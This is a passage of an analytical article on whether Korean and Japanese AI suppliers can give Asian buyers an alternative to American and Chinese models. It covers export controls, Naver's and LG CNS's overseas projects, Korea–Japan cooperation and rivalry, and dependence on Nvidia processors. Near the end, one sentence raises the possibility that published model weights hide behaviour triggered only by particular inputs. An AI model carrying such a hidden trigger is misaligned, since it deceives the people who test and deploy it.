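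The draft has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later. Beijing took comments on the draft until 15 November. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, said the requirement to register exports would apply immediately and that controls usually did not amount to a ban.

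Korean and Japanese suppliers can offer some reassurance because neither government has restricted access to its country's AI models. But Japan used exports in a political dispute in 2019, when it tightened controls on chip materials for Korea. Customers would be safest with published weights and a contract for long-term support. A Korean supplier could offer both, and its government would have less reason than Washington or Beijing to interfere.

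### What the two countries have exported

Naver has the most varied overseas business of the companies in the national model competition. Its projects include work outside Asia.

| Project | Announced | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver in Saudi Arabia | October 2023 | About $100 million | Digital copies of five cities, for planning and flood simulation |
| Naver and Siam AI in Thailand | May 2025 | – | Thai language model and a tourism assistant |
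| Naver, Nvidia and partners in Morocco | June 2025 | Planned 500 megawatts | Data centre to serve customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| LG CNS in Indonesia | August 2025 | About 100 billion won ($69 million) | Construction of an AI data centre in Jakarta |

The Thai project comes closest to what Handelsblatt described. Naver brings experience in training a model for a language other than English, and Siam AI, a Thai cloud company, provides local data and Nvidia processors. The Saudi contract is mostly for mapping and simulation. In Indonesia, LG CNS, the LG group's information technology company, is building a data centre whose tenants can run any model. The Saudi and Indonesian contracts together are worth about $170 million, less than 0.02% of the value of the San Francisco deals.

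In *All In*, a report for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, Hyejin Kim and Erik Mobrand wrote that Korean firms like the chip start-up Rebellions advertise their independence from the US and China, and that this has attracted customers and investors. They gave the example of Saudi Arabia, whose government they said was reluctant to use American generative AI models for linguistic and political reasons. The venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested $15 million in Rebellions in 2024.

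That reluctance has limits. In May 2025 Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, agreed to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors as the first part of a much larger order. Saudi Arabia seems to want Korean suppliers as well as American ones.

Japan has concentrated on cooperation between governments. At a summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi proposed an initiative to develop AI with the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Japanese and ASEAN digital ministers agreed in January 2026 to work together on AI development. Such programmes can build trust and train engineers, but Southeast Asian companies cannot yet buy a Japanese national model.

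Diplomacy may help Korea too. President Lee visited Singapore, the Philippines, India and Vietnam in the first seven months of 2026, and Chanlett-Avery and Lee wrote that most of Seoul's work with developing countries focuses on India and Southeast Asia. They think Korea could help developing countries adopt AI because it is strong in developing and using the technology, and they see its rise from poverty as an example for them. That example may make Korea a sympathetic partner, but its models would still need to perform well in local languages such as Vietnamese.

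### Partners or rivals

Korea and Japan would offer Asia more if they worked together. Korea has memory chips and several working AI models, while Japan has chip materials, industrial robots and long experience of financing projects in Southeast Asia. Their combined GDP is nearly $6 trillion at July's exchange rates, so a company that could sell easily in both countries would have a large home market before it expanded elsewhere.

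The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry has repeatedly proposed an EU-style economic community with Japan. Its chairman is SK's Chey Tae-won, whose chipmaker buys heavily from Japanese suppliers. In a survey for the chamber, 69.8% of Koreans and 59.8% of Japanese supported forming such a bloc, either immediately or over the medium term (Jhoo, 2026, *70% of Koreans back pursuing EU-style economic community with Japan*). The survey covered only 500 people in each country, and answers to a general question about a bloc don't show whether people would accept its drawbacks.

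The idea has some support in the Japanese press. On 4 December Shigesaburo Okumura, an editorial writer at Nikkei, argued that Japan should accept Korea as an equal economic partner. Korea has overtaken Japan in GDP per person and become more competitive in chips, AI and nuclear power, according to 이's (2026) summary, *50년 전 韓경제 무시하던 日…"이제 추월, 파트너로 받아들일 각오해야*. According to his headline, Okumura's proposal required resolve from Japan now that Korea had overtaken it, which suggests that pride is one of the obstacles.

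Political relations have improved since the 2019 dispute. Lee hosted Takaichi in his home town of Andong on 19 May 2026, and a columnist in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo called the meeting a first step towards a strategic partnership. Companies from the two countries had already begun working together. Samsung announced in 2023 that it would spend 40 billion yen on a chip packaging research centre in Yokohama, with the Japanese government paying up to half. In 2024 Samsung won an order to make 2-nanometre AI processors for the Japanese company Preferred Networks, a small example of the two countries producing AI hardware without Nvidia.

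Such cooperation can be fragile, as the history of the messaging app Line shows. Naver created Line, which became the leading messaging service in Japan and Thailand, and later put it into a joint venture with SoftBank. After a data leak, Japan's communications ministry told Line's Japanese operator in 2024 to review its capital ties with Naver. Many Koreans saw this as an attempt to push Naver out, and the two owners did not agree on a sale. Line would be an obvious way to distribute a joint AI service because it already reaches tens of millions of people in Southeast Asia. But the dispute arose because Japanese officials were uneasy about a Korean company's access to Japanese data, and that concern matters more with sovereign AI.

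Competition is most direct in robotics, where both countries want a large share of the world market and plan to train their own models on factory data. Their companies are also buying expertise abroad. Hyundai bought control of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics from SoftBank in 2021, and in October 2025 SoftBank agreed to pay $5.4 billion for the robot business of the Swiss company ABB.

Even so, Korean robot makers need Japanese parts such as precision gears, and Japanese robot makers need Korean memory chips. Chinese companies already ship most of the world's humanoid robots, so each country has more to fear from China than from the other. A shared standard for robot data would help both, but neither government has made one a priority.

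### A third option that runs on American processors

A supplier can be a useful alternative without making every part of its product. Buyers treat Moonshot's Kimi as an alternative to Claude, even though Moonshot has used Nvidia's H200 processors to develop and test it. A Thai ministry that distrusts both Washington and Beijing would benefit from a Korean model with published weights, a generous licence and engineers it can call.

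Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep supplying sovereign AI projects. Kan and colleagues argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share of new computing capacity, which could leave Nvidia with only two major customers. Sovereign AI projects give it more customers, which makes it an ally of Korean and Japanese ambitions, though it could not ignore an order from the American government.

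Korean and Japanese suppliers may also cause buyers less trouble with Washington than Chinese ones. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, days after the United States warned that using such chips could violate its export rules. The Malaysian government retracted the announcement within about a day. A system that runs a Korean model on Nvidia chips would be much less likely to provoke such a dispute.

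The main objection is that Asian buyers can already combine American and Chinese technology themselves. An Indonesian company can download Qwen for free, train it further in Indonesian and run it on Nvidia processors in Jakarta. Beijing cannot switch that model off. A Korean or Japanese model would add little protection, because on the same processors it would be just as exposed to an American embargo.

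South Korea and Japan also face competition from other countries that could offer an alternative to US and Chinese AI. Kim reported that the French AI company Mistral and the Dutch lithography machine maker ASML agreed in December to cooperate on securing computing power for European models. The United Arab Emirates has its own Falcon models. Asian buyers who want to avoid US and Chinese AI will not necessarily choose a South Korean or Japanese supplier.

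The objection is strong for general-purpose chatbots but weaker for work where trust matters more than benchmark scores. A defence ministry may refuse to use Chinese weights because testing cannot rule out hidden behaviour that only particular inputs trigger. A carmaker buying Japanese robots may want the model, the machine and the maintenance from one company. In these markets, Korea and Japan could become a real alternative within a few years, particularly if Korean developers improved their models' command of Southeast Asian languages and Japan's national model worked well in factories. For most other customers, a cheaper and more capable Chinese model on American processors will remain the obvious choice as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their weights.
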